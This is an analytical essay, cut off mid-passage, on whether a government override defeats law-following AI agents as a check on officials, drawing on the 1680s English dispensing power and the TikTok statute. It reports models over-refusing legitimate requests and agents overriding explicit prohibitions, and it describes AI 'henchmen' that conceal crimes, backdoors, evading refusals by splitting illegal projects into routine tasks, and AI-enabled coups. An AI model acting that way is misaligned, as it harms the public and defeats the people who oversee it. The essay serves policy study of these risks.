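# Does a Government Override Defeat Law-Following AI as a Check on the Executive?

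## Law-following AI and the check it is meant to place on officials

Law-following AI (LFAI) is a proposal about AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. A law-following agent refuses an illegal order even when the order comes from its principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. It also avoids illegal means when carrying out a lawful order. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two other legal scholars, is the fullest statement of the idea.

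Proponents of law-following AI worry mainly about its absence in government. Officials have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. If software takes over the work and never refuses, an official can more easily get around a court ruling or a statute. Law-following agents would restore the possibility of refusal. Whether that check lasts depends on who has the power to lift the refusal, and in the United States all three branches of government could claim that power.

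Congress passes statutes, funds agencies, and can remove officers, including the president, by impeachment. The executive, headed by the president, carries out the laws through its departments, police agencies and armed forces. Courts decide what the law requires in particular disputes, can order an official to stop an action, and issue search warrants. A president must comply with a final judgment even while disagreeing with it, according to *The President’s Duty To Obey Court Judgments*, a brief from the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group. But Congress and the courts have few staff to carry out their decisions and rely on executive employees to do it, so it matters a great deal whether those employees, or the AI systems that replace them, follow the law or their superiors' orders.

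### Agents and henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that "can do anything a human can do in front of a computer" as well as a human expert. They acknowledged that the agents of early 2025 fell well short of this, and were writing about the systems that AI companies were trying to build. A statute would probably need a broader definition, as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, the record of a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge.

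A loyal AI agent that follows the law will refuse to commit a crime even when its principal would gain from it. A loyal agent that treats the law only as a source of risk to its principal is called an AI henchman. A henchman will often obey the law anyway, just as drug smugglers keep to the speed limit because a traffic stop could lead police to the cargo. But it has no reason to obey once the risk of detection is low enough.

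In legal philosophy, Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described a "bad man" who wants to know the law only to predict what will happen to him. H.L.A. Hart, by contrast, described people who accept a legal rule as a guide to their own conduct, whatever they think of its morality. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that act like Hart's people. That behavior is enough for their purpose, and they leave open whether software could ever accept a rule in this way.

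*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter version of the case, illustrates the difference with a tax example. Henchmen at the tax agency could pick political opponents for audits without leaving a record of the decision, so a victim would have nothing to base a lawsuit on. Law-following agents would refuse an instruction to discriminate. If they were given only a vague instruction to be useful to the administration, they would not come up with this tactic themselves.

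The proposal centers on the Constitution, the criminal law and the basic law of civil wrongs, rather than requiring obedience to every law. Its authors are open to letting an agent run some legal risk in doubtful cases. They have good reason to be, because people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they approve of, such as traffic laws, and an agent that never made exceptions would enforce its rules perfectly. The case for constraining agents to follow the law is strongest in the government's coercive work, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as surveillance, investigation, prosecution, law enforcement and incarceration. An agent that drafts leaflets for national parks may not need the constraint.

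Current models can read laws in ordinary language, so nobody would have to translate statutes into computer code. A capable agent could look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. Participants in the Cambridge workshop also considered agents that predict how a court would rule. That approach would put the courts' reading of the law ahead of the principal's, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan acknowledge raises an open question, since the president has some authority to interpret the law for the executive branch.

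For enforcement, they suggest that Congress make funding conditional on the government proving, before it deploys agents, that they follow the law on a specified test. An agent could pass the test and still break the law later, because it might behave well only when observed or contain a "backdoor", a secret phrase that lets anyone who knows it switch off the constraint.

### AI in the US government by late 2026

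Federal agencies already use a good deal of AI, although the official figures do not count agents separately. The White House budget office's April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, of which 1,818 had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The agencies class 445 as high-impact, meaning that the system can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for a citizen. The Justice Department accounts for 114 of these and Homeland Security for 55, according to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*.

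These totals count chatbots and text summarizers together with any more autonomous systems. They are also a poor guide to military use, because the Defense Department is exempt from some of the reporting, as GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in 2025.

Jamison (2026) reports in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that more than 70 percent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, use large language models. According to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said in October that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who stays involved in what the AI does. If other departments agree, people will drop out of these processes before anyone has settled whether the software should refuse an illegal order.

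### What restrains human staff

An employee who carries out an illegal order risks prosecution. Federal law makes it a crime, punishable in extreme cases by death, for officials to willfully deprive people of their constitutional rights. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presidents are absolutely immune from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers, but their subordinates can still be prosecuted. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check", though the prospect of a presidential pardon must weaken it.

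Lawsuits constrain officials less than one might expect. Section 1983, a statute, lets victims sue state officials for violating their rights. The equivalent suit against federal officials rests on a 1971 Supreme Court decision that the Court has since severely narrowed. Even when plaintiffs win, the wrongdoer rarely pays, because public employers almost always pay on behalf of their police officers. It is still unpleasant for officials to be sued or to testify before a hostile congressional committee.

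Other restraints don't need a court. Many people obey the law because they think they should, and federal employees swear an oath to discharge their duties faithfully. Employees who dislike an order can also tell Congress or a reporter. OPM has proposed that all federal workers sign non-disclosure agreements, and a bill in Congress would deny it the funds for the plan (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*).

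Federal employees also have a legal right to refuse orders that would require them to break the law, and the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids agencies to punish them for doing so. A U.S. House of Representatives report describes the provision as a rejection of the older policy, "obey first, grieve later". The Follow the Rules Act of 2017 extended the protection to orders that would violate a rule or regulation, so it covers routine cases, such as an instruction to ignore published procurement rules or to spend money against the terms Congress set. An employee who loses a job over a refusal can appeal to the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board, as Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) explains.

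Federal employees' right to refuse unlawful orders is weaker in practice than it looks. Most of them do not know they have it, according to Brookings' *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* Soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, but the law does not clearly define an unlawful order, as Maurer (2026) complains in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*.

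The president has also narrowed the group with full protection. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) describes an order, signed by President Trump on June 3, 2026, that made about 8,000 federal employees removable at will. Nearly all hold senior grades, and the listed positions include a significant number of attorneys, whom an official would ask whether a plan is legal. Bednar expects the administration, which originally estimated 50,000 positions, to add more later. Defense One (2026) reported that whistleblower complaints from this group now go to the general counsel of the employee's own agency instead of the Office of Special Counsel. Unions and advocacy groups have challenged the scheme in court. Whatever the courts decide, the human check that LFAI competes with is patchy and, in some places, getting weaker.

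### What a loyal agent lacks

O'Keefe and colleagues test the difference with a case set in a prison. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month, or his eyesight will be permanently damaged. After he insults a guard, the warden decides to make an example of him and forges a note in which the prison physician tells the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner calls his lawyer, who cannot call back until the next day, when his eyesight has already been damaged.

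A prisoner has a legal remedy if a human warden intentionally interferes with prescribed treatment. Such interference violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, and the rule is clear enough that the warden would probably have no immunity. The example assumes a state, like Alabama, that no one can sue directly, but the prisoner can still sue the warden under Section 1983, and the state will likely pay.

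Now suppose that an AI agent runs the prison, sending instructions to the staff through a digital interface, and forges the same note. The prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged, and he has no one to sue. He cannot sue the agent, because Section 1983 allows suits only against a "person" and software is not one. He has no claim against the pharmacist, who acted on a forgery, because an innocent mistake does not violate the Eighth Amendment. The state has no employee's liability to cover, and its immunity prevents him from suing it directly.

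The authors chose facts that rule out every legal remedy. A state with weaker immunity might have to pay, and a human official who had told the agent to punish the prisoner could presumably still be sued. The example is strongest when the agent chose the method itself or when nobody can trace the order, and AI henchmen would be good at producing both situations. They might also hide a crime from their principal, who could then deny knowing about it.

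The other restraints fail in a similar way. An AI agent does not fear prison and has no reputation to lose. Prosecutors often work their way up a conspiracy by offering a junior member a deal, but an agent has no selfish reason to take one, and its operator may be able to erase its memory. It will not feel guilty about what it did or go to the press. Laws against firing an employee who refuses an order do not make an agent independent, because a department that dislikes its answers can replace it.

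The only remaining restraint is the henchman's concern for its principal. This may restrain an agent that works for a prison warden, who can lose a lawsuit, but it does much less to restrain one that works for the president. Lawyers disagree about how far presidential immunity reaches, but a president who believes, rightly or not, that it is broad may feel safe enough to give the order, and a henchman that shared the belief would see little reason to hold back.

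Scholars at the Cambridge workshop raised many objections to LFAI, including that imposing legal duties on software could draw attention away from the companies that build it. Few disputed that liability would deter AI government agents less than human ones. A fairer objection is that the AI henchman is an idealization. Developers do not yet know how to make an agent that reliably does what its principal intends, and several already instruct their agents to obey the law. Real agents may therefore refuse some illegal orders, though a court or legislature could hardly count on that.

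### Ruling without cooperation

The same reasoning applies to the seizure of a whole state. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and each of them can hold back, as some soldiers in Seoul did during the martial law of December 2024. Resistance from ordinary workers can also make a coup economically pointless. O'Keefe and colleagues, drawing on an unpublished manuscript by Moritz von Knebel, argue that replacing these people with loyal machines would remove much of this protection. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power.

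The argument doesn't have much force unless AI agents replace a great many human officials. Chatbots in a benefits office do not affect the army's loyalties. The argument becomes serious if agents fly military drones or pass orders to human troops, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect that government agents could do both. One answer would be to keep agents out of government altogether. They take no firm position on when that would be right, but they are reluctant to give up the better public services that agents could bring.

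Even a perfectly law-following AI workforce would restore only part of the check that human staff provide. A clerk may balk at an order that is lawful but cruel, while a law-following agent would carry it out unless something other than its legal constraint stopped it. The authors see an advantage in this because elected legislatures make the law, whereas a private company would otherwise have to choose the moral values that decide when an agent refuses. Refusals by agents could also be easier to overcome. A president facing a reluctant human workforce has to persuade or replace thousands of people, but one act could end the refusal of every copy of an agent at once, either by making the conduct lawful or by imposing an override that leaves it illegal.

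## What an executive override is, and the argument that it defeats the check

Suppose a police department asks a law-following agent to read a suspect's email. The department has no warrant, so the search would violate the Fourth Amendment, and the agent refuses. The next day a judge signs a valid warrant, and the agent carries out the search. It does so because the warrant made the search legal, not because anyone switched off its legal constraints.

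A warrant of this kind is a legalizing authorization, which makes the conduct lawful and so leaves a law-following agent no legal reason to refuse. An override makes the agent stop refusing even though the conduct is still unlawful. If the police chief had typed in a password that made the agent read the email without a warrant, that would have been an override, even if the chief sincerely believed the search was justified. The test for telling the two apart is whether a court that knew all the facts would still find the conduct unlawful.

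### Authorizations that change what is lawful

A statute can make a whole class of actions lawful, as a warrant does for one search. Some executive acts also make conduct lawful because a statute gives them that effect. One example is covert action, in which the US government operates abroad and hides its role. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president may authorize such an operation only after determining that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. This determination is called a finding.

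*Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (Congressional Research Service, 2018) lists the conditions for a finding. The president must put it in writing, within 48 hours if the matter is urgent, and must name each agency authorized to take part. The congressional intelligence committees should generally receive it before the operation starts. A finding cannot approve an action that has already happened or authorize one that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The last limit also appeared in the U.S. Code (2009) under an older section number.

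A law-following agent at the CIA would therefore refuse to start a covert operation without a valid finding and would go ahead once it had one. It would still refuse to bug a senator's office, even if the finding called for it. The limit does not cover foreign law, which covert operations often break, so the agent's designers would have to decide separately whether it should obey the laws of other countries.

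A president's secret approval does not make a crime lawful when no statute gives it that effect. In 1806 two men stood trial for trying to launch an expedition from the United States against Spanish America. They claimed that President Jefferson and Secretary of State Madison had secretly approved it. Justice William Paterson, who presided, held that their evidence of this approval was immaterial.

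Courts and legislatures can't legalize everything either. O'Keefe and colleagues cite *Federalist* No. 78, in which Alexander Hamilton argued that no legislative act contrary to the Constitution can be valid. An agent that follows the Constitution would still have to refuse to search homes at will if a statute allowed it, or to torture a prisoner if a judge signed a warrant for it. But an agent that questioned every warrant would be dangerous too, so it should presumably accept a warrant unless it is obviously defective, much as a police officer does.

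### The forms an override could take

An executive that wanted to lift the refusal without changing the law would have several ways to try.

| Form | How it could end the refusal |
|---|---|
| Technical key | An operator enters a password, rewrites the agent's standing instructions or installs a different model. |
| Waiver | An official declares that a legal requirement does not apply to a task. |
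| Certification | An official vouches for the facts that would make the conduct lawful, and the agent does not check them. |
| Binding legal opinion | Government lawyers call the conduct lawful, and the agent has to accept their reading. |
| Promise not to prosecute | Prosecutors assure the people involved that they will bring no charges. |
| Pardon | The president removes the criminal penalty for a federal offense. |
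| Contract term | The supplier agrees to deliver an agent that will not refuse certain requests. |

Some of these are overrides only in certain circumstances. Congress sometimes lets an official waive a requirement, and a waiver within the limits Congress set changes what is lawful. A truthful certification can do the same, but a false one works as an override because the facts that would justify the conduct do not exist. Legal opinions are the hardest to classify because the lawyers may be right about the law.

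An agency that can order a model with different rules has, in effect, a technical key, and does not need a password to the existing model. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, a 2026 article about the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, reports that Anthropic told *TIME* it would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. A different constitution could still be just as strict about the law.

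Pardons and promises not to prosecute do not make illegal conduct legal. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent predicting court rulings should not count on persuading the president to issue a pardon, because a pardon has no bearing on legality. An AI henchman would count on it, since a pardon removes a risk to its principal. Many humans would too, so a pardon may matter most as an inducement to the person who holds the technical key.

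There is some evidence that current models can reason about penalties as henchmen do. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as purchasing assistants for a company. The models' instructions contained an environmental regulation, and suppliers that complied with it cost nearly twice as much as those that did not. Telling a model the penalty could lead it to treat the legal duty as a cost-benefit calculation that favored breaking the rule. The experiment did not involve pardons, but a model that weighs a fine against the savings would probably be more willing to break the rule if promised that nobody would collect the fine.

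A president can easily arrange such a promise, because the president sets the priorities of federal prosecutors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2, 2026, that directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who employ AI agents to do it. The attorney general could also quietly decline to prosecute a favored group. The promise is less secure than a pardon, because a later administration might still prosecute them.

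### Why an executive override seems to defeat the check

In *AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask how far it is desirable to build legal constraints into military AI that commanders cannot easily override. They do not answer the question. The argument for making executives in general unable to lift the constraint can be reconstructed as follows:

1. The purpose of the check is to stop an official, X, from having illegal orders carried out.
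2. X, or someone who answers to X, can lift the agent's refusal.
3. When X wants an illegal order carried out, X has the same reason to want the refusal lifted.
4. So the refusal stops X only when X agrees to be stopped.

The third step has exceptions. X may not know that the order is illegal, and a refusal with an explanation could then be enough. X may also fear leaving a trace. These exceptions protect the public only from careless or timid officials, but the check is supposed to work on determined ones too.

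The second step depends on who X is. If only the president can lift the refusal, agents would still constrain cabinet secretaries and prison wardens. A warden who wanted to withhold a prisoner's medicine, for example, would need the president's help to get agents to do it. An override reserved for the president defeats the check on the president but leaves most of the check on everyone below. The remaining check is valuable because few prison abuses originate in the White House. Agents would also still avoid choosing illegal means on their own whenever nobody used the override.

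An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the person who controls the override. Suppose an official's illegal plan needs 50 employees, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The probability that nobody refuses is only 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 7.7 percent, so the official faces a 92 percent chance of at least one refusal. One refusal may not stop the plan, because the official can give the work to someone else, but it creates a witness and may encourage others to refuse. Real employees influence one another, so their refusals are not independent, and the true chance of at least one refusal could be much lower.

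If 50 copies of one model replace the employees, the copies will tend to refuse or comply together because they share the same training and instructions. A model that refuses clearly illegal orders 99 percent of the time offers better protection than the 50 employees did, unless the official can switch off the refusal, in which case it offers no protection against that official.

Intermediate arrangements are possible. If three technicians must cooperate to lift the refusal, and each is as compliant as the employees were, all three will go along about 86 percent of the time, leaving only a 14 percent chance that someone objects. If the official instead needs approval from an outside body that wrongly approves one illegal request in ten, the refusal holds 89 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.9), nearly as often as at least one of the original employees would have refused. Buying models from several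 suppliers would help a little, but not if the same official could override them all.

The problem is most serious at the top of the executive branch. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the presidency. It could make emergencies permanent, allow the government to enforce every minor rule, flood the public with official messages, and hide military decisions inside systems that nobody can inspect. It could also give the president direct control over the decisions of nearly three million employees, which no president has had in practice. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and find that nothing happened.

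Rozenshtein imagines a "cognitive proxy", a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. It could check every government memo against the president's likely wishes. A president with such a system would not have to override refusals one at a time, because every agent's standing instructions could already reflect what the president wanted.

O'Keefe and colleagues add in their 2026 research agenda that agents can act before a court has time to intervene and may conceal which part of government was responsible. They ask whether designers could make government agents comply automatically with court orders or report abuses to Congress. Neither design would help much if the executive could disable it.

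### Whether models already defer to officials

An official would not need an override if models obeyed anyone who claimed high office. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given models the same illegal order while varying the office of the person who gave it, though some studies have tested related questions.

In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. In one scenario, the user wanted a facial recognition system to disrupt protests and identify the organizers. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance. When the request was direct, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every time and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of the time. Grok 4 complied with half of the requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

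Hall then made the requests harder to recognize, in six levels. Euphemisms made the models somewhat more compliant. At the hardest level, the models received a routine programming task in software whose authoritarian purpose was obvious from the rest of the code, and all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database of social credit scores without questioning the database's purpose. Hall had not yet compared the AI judges with human judges, and some scenarios, such as slanting answers to suit a business partner, are not necessarily illegal. But the result suggests that someone could easily get around a refusal by dividing an illegal project into ordinary-looking tasks and never describing the whole project.

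In one case in *ABench* (2026), a test of models' values under pressure, the model plays a police captain, and a governor asks it to support security checks that citizens would have to pass before they could vote. The case is based on Chinese law, under which these checks would be unconstitutional. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 for refusing, Doubao 1.6 scored 81 and MiniMax scored 57, while the other models scored 0. This is a single case, and it has no version in which an ordinary citizen makes the request, so the governor's title may have made no difference.

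Claiming authority can even make a model refuse more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) describes tests of four small models of the kind that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. The models refused more requests when a lawyer or a supreme court was invoked at the start than when the same requests had no such introduction. On sexual material, the model Apertus went from 4 refusals to 34 when the request mentioned a lawyer. This is a nuisance for real courts, but it suggests that invoking legal authority is a poor way to overcome refusals, at least with small models.

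Control over a model's standing instructions seems to matter more than an official title. *AuAu* (2026) found that a simple authoritarian standing instruction greatly increased the authoritarian tendencies in models' answers, and only two of 17 models were robust. The tests measured attitudes and choices in text, not illegal acts. Still, a government department that runs its own agents would normally write their standing instructions, so it may already hold something close to a technical key.

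In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful military targeting orders and treated refusals as a sign that a model follows the law. Even a high refusal rate would be weak evidence that a model would refuse a real official, who could disguise the order. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) also cites Anthropic experiments in which capable agents often overrode explicit prohibitions without being prompted to misbehave.

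### The case for letting the executive override

The case for an executive override draws partly on published arguments and partly on a reconstruction of what a government could reasonably say. It begins with the fact that AI systems get the law wrong. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 percent of 14,650 requests. They often engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve to be obeyed but still declined to help. A government AI agent with this habit might enforce an invalid local rule against a federal official who was entitled to ignore it.

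Performance varies widely with the model and the task. *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* reports tests on corporate law in which an investigation or a bankruptcy made an ordinary act, such as editing a document or trading stock, illegal. The best models consistently helped with the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones. But every model tested for *WARBENCH* (2026) had gaps in compliance with the law of war across 136 scenarios. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent.

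These failures support having some way to correct an agent, but they don't show that the executive should control the correction. An override cannot fix the errors in *WARBENCH*, where the models chose unlawful force, because it only removes refusals. When an agent wrongly refuses to do something lawful, the official needs someone to confirm that it is lawful. An official who honestly thinks the agent is mistaken and one who wants to break the law will both say that the agent has misread the statute. The official's subordinate is badly placed to tell these two cases apart, and a judge is better placed but slower.

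The democratic argument is harder to dismiss. Rozenshtein presents a version based on two Supreme Court decisions, from 2010 and 2020, which stress that the whole nation elects the president. If that entitles the president to control the executive branch, then a system that applies the president's preferences to every decision looks like perfect democratic accountability. Rozenshtein thinks this conclusion is absurd and takes it as a reason to doubt that theory of presidential control. He thinks the friction that slow, independent-minded officials create may help protect the country from tyranny.

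Hall gives a different version, without fully endorsing it, which is that private companies should not dictate to an elected government which requests are acceptable. This objection is strong against an agent that refuses lawful orders because its manufacturer dislikes them, but weaker against one that enforces statutes, since voters elect Congress too. It still has some force there, because the company's training would influence how the agent read a vague statute. But an executive override would be an odd remedy, because it would also release the president from clear statutes. Voters also cannot punish an override they never hear about, and a second-term president will not face them again.

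A wrong refusal can also kill people. O'Keefe and colleagues record that participants in the Cambridge workshop considered an autonomous weapon that refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the allied troops relying on it. The law requires the designers of such a weapon to weigh civilian harm against military advantage but gives them no formula for doing so. The US government wants firm control over these systems. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 told the Pentagon to make its AI steerable and controllable, and to revise its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days so that AI respects the chain of command.

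When an AI agent wrongly refuses a task, the best response is often to let a person do it. A soldier who believes the target is lawful can fire and take responsibility. That saves the allied troops without making any AI agent willing to break the law, and it keeps a person involved who could refuse. It won't work if the task is too fast for people, or if the department has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it. Then the choice is between an override and very quick authorization, a choice surveillance law has faced for decades.

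The last point in favor is that officials may hesitate to use an override that leaves a record. A system could require a named official to sign a statement of reasons and send it to Congress, much as the covert-action statute requires a finding. This could deter ordinary officials, who can lose their jobs or go to prison. The argument is weaker for presidents. On January 17, 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that authorized the secret transfer of missiles to Iran. Several months later, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee and the CIA director reportedly agreed that the committee would get advance notice of such deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Congress learned of the Iranian shipments only after the press exposed them that November. The signed finding deterred nobody because the people who might have objected could not see it.

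Presidential immunity weakens the deterrent further. Ghiotto (2025), in *(Un)lawful Orders*, argues that after *Trump v. United States* the military should be the final check on a president who tries to use it for crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine that check failing in 2032, when a fictional President Palmer orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her election opponent. The agents hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The order is unlawful even if Palmer is immune from prosecution, and a human soldier would have a duty to disobey it. A log with her name in it would give Palmer little reason to stop, though it might worry an aide who had to countersign.

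### Three rules for lifting a refusal

The issuer is the body whose act ends the refusal. In the rules below, the issuer is the executive, a court or a legislature. The rules also fit cases without AI, in which the release frees people from a legal limit.

1. Release by the executive alone. The president or a subordinate can end the refusal without anyone else's approval, whether or not the conduct is lawful.

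2. Release by court order. The refusal stands until a judge authorizes the conduct within the limits of the law. This gives judges a great deal of power, since one ruling could change the behavior of every government agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law that governs these agents.

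3. Release by statute. The refusal stands until the legislature makes the conduct lawful, within the limits of the Constitution. Much then depends on the trigger, the finding that brings the power into use. If Congress allows agents to seize private property during an emergency, and lets the president decide when there is one, the legislature has issued the release but the president can set it off alone.

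## Excusing people from statutes: the English Crown in the 1680s and TikTok in 2025

English kings claimed two powers to release people from Parliament's statutes without Parliament's consent. The dispensing power let a king excuse a particular person from a law, and the suspending power let him set the law aside for everyone. James II used both between 1685 and 1688, which helped bring about his overthrow.

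### Catholic officers and the Test Act

Parliament passed the Test Act in 1673 to keep Catholics out of public office. Anyone who took a civil or military post had to take communion in the Church of England and swear the oaths of allegiance and supremacy, the second of which recognized the king as head of the Church. An officer who did not do both within about three months forfeited £500, and any private person could sue for the money.

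James was a Catholic. In 1685 he raised an army against his nephew, the Duke of Monmouth, who had tried to seize the throne, and gave some of the commissions to Catholics. The rebellion soon collapsed, but James kept the army and refused Parliament's requests to dismiss the Catholic officers, according to a University of Southern Queensland account. Parliament would not relax the religious laws. James sent its members home in November 1685, and no parliament met again until he had lost the crown.

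The king still wanted the judges to confirm that he could excuse his officers, and *Godden v Hales* gave them the opportunity. Sir Edward Hales, a colonel who had converted to Catholicism, had not taken the oaths, and a court at Rochester convicted him. Arthur Godden then sued him for the £500. The two sides had arranged the suit beforehand so that Hales could answer that he held letters patent, a formal royal grant, excusing him from the oaths. An editor's note in *Records of Judicial Cases*, a collection of trial documents from the period, describes the arrangement. Neither side wanted the king to lose, but Godden's claim looks like an ordinary action for debt in the version of the pleadings printed in 1689 as *Arguments upon Sir Edward Hale's Case, Baronet*.

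James had also asked the judges for their views in advance and dismissed those who would not support him. In Macaulay's *The History of England, from the Accession of James II*, the king predicts to Sir Thomas Jones, the Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, that he will soon have twelve judges who agree with him. Jones replies that James might find "twelve Judges of your mind, but hardly twelve lawyers". James dismissed Jones and three colleagues, though some accounts put the total at six of the twelve judges. He also dismissed the solicitor general, Heneage Finch, for refusing to argue the king's case. One of the new judges was Christopher Milton, the poet's brother, who leaned toward Catholicism and so had a personal interest in the dispensing power.

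On June 21, 1686, Chief Justice Edward Herbert announced that eleven of the twelve judges sided with the king. Street dissented, and Powell concurred after asking for more time to think. Herbert reasoned that the kings of England were sovereign and that the laws were their laws, so they could dispense with penal laws in particular cases when necessary. He added that "of those reasons and those necessities, the king himself is sole judge". He also held that no one could take this power away, because the people had never granted it. On this reasoning, James could both declare the necessity and issue the release, so the requirement of necessity did not constrain him.

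Herbert did have some legal support. Older authorities allowed the king to exempt particular people from a statute because Parliament, when drafting a general prohibition, could not foresee everyone it would harm. That is a sensible reason for exceptions, and it resembles the modern worry about software that applies a rule too literally. The Test Act was also harsh, since it shut people out of public life for their religion. But Parliament had meant to exclude Catholic officers, so James was not correcting an oversight when he used exceptions to appoint them. In July 1686 he also put four Catholics on the Privy Council, his body of official advisers.

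It is hard to know how the judges would have ruled if James had left them alone. Some of those he kept may have sincerely agreed with him, but their approval is weak evidence of what the law was, because he sought it only after removing the people most likely to disagree. Even Herbert was not compliant enough when James wanted to punish deserters as soldiers in peacetime, which the common law did not permit. James moved him out of the King's Bench and replaced him with Sir Robert Wright.

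### The Seven Bishops

In April 1687 James went from excusing individuals to suspending whole laws. His Declaration of Indulgence lifted the penalties for worshipping outside the Church of England and ended the religious oaths for officeholders. It gave Catholics and Protestant dissenters real freedom, and the Quaker William Penn supported it. A year later James reissued it and ordered the bishops to distribute copies to be read aloud in every church.

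The Archbishop of Canterbury and six other bishops petitioned James not to insist that they help spread the declaration. They wrote that it relied on a dispensing power that Parliament had often declared illegal, and that they could not in conscience take part. James had them arrested and tried for seditious libel.

The four judges of the King's Bench split evenly when they addressed the jury in June 1688. Wright and Allybone thought the petition was a libel, and Allybone told the jury that private people had no business writing about the government at all. Allybone was a Catholic who could sit as a judge only because James had excused him from the Test Act. Holloway saw no libel in a humble petition. Powell had gone along with the judgment in Hales's case two years earlier, but he now said he knew of no case recognizing a power to dispense with the laws on religion. He warned that if the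 king had such a power, "there will need no parliament".

The jury acquitted the bishops. *Bushell's Case* had established in 1670 that judges could not fine or imprison jurors for their verdict, so James had less power over the twelve jurors than over the four judges. He still had some influence over juries, and Parliament later complained that "partial, corrupt" people had served on them in other political trials.

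### What Parliament abolished in 1689

James fled at the end of 1688, after his son-in-law William of Orange had landed with an army. Parliament offered the throne to William and his wife Mary, together with a declaration of rights, and in December 1689 it made the declaration a statute, the Bill of Rights. The statute declares it illegal to suspend laws without Parliament's consent, but it outlaws dispensing with them only "as it hath beene assumed and exercised of late", presumably because Parliament did not want to condemn every exception that earlier kings had granted.

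Kings had usually dispensed by writing *non obstante* ("notwithstanding") into a grant, so that the grant took effect in spite of a named statute. A later clause declared all such dispensations void in future unless the statute itself allowed them. Parliament would therefore decide which laws had exceptions. Of the three rules for lifting a refusal, England replaced release by the executive alone with release by statute.

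In the Bill of Rights, Parliament also blamed "evill Councellors Judges and Ministers" for helping James, but the Bill did not stop a king from dismissing judges. Parliament protected judges' tenure later, in the Act of Settlement of 1701.

This history shows that release by court order protects the public only if the executive has not picked the judges who decide. A US president cannot repeat the purge of 1686, because federal judges normally serve for life. But presidents nominate all of them, subject to the Senate's approval, and a party that holds both the White House and the Senate for long enough can lawfully reshape the courts. The randomly drawn panel of district judges that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would stop an administration from choosing a friendly judge for a particular case, but it would help much less if most of the judges in the pool were friendly. The panel would also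 need to hear from someone with a reason to oppose the release, which the judges in Hales's case did not do.

### The TikTok statute

In April 2024 Congress passed a law giving the Chinese company ByteDance 270 days to give up control of the US operations of its video app, TikTok. *Trump Is Defying the Law to Keep TikTok Alive* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the president could extend the deadline once, by 90 days, on evidence that a sale was in progress. After the deadline, American companies could not lawfully distribute, maintain or update the app while it remained under Chinese control, and those that did risked large fines.

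TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) on January 17. It accepted that the government had an important interest in preventing China from collecting data on TikTok's 170 million American users. At about the same time, the outgoing Biden administration said it would not enforce the law, a reversal that Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) mocked. The ban took effect on January 19.

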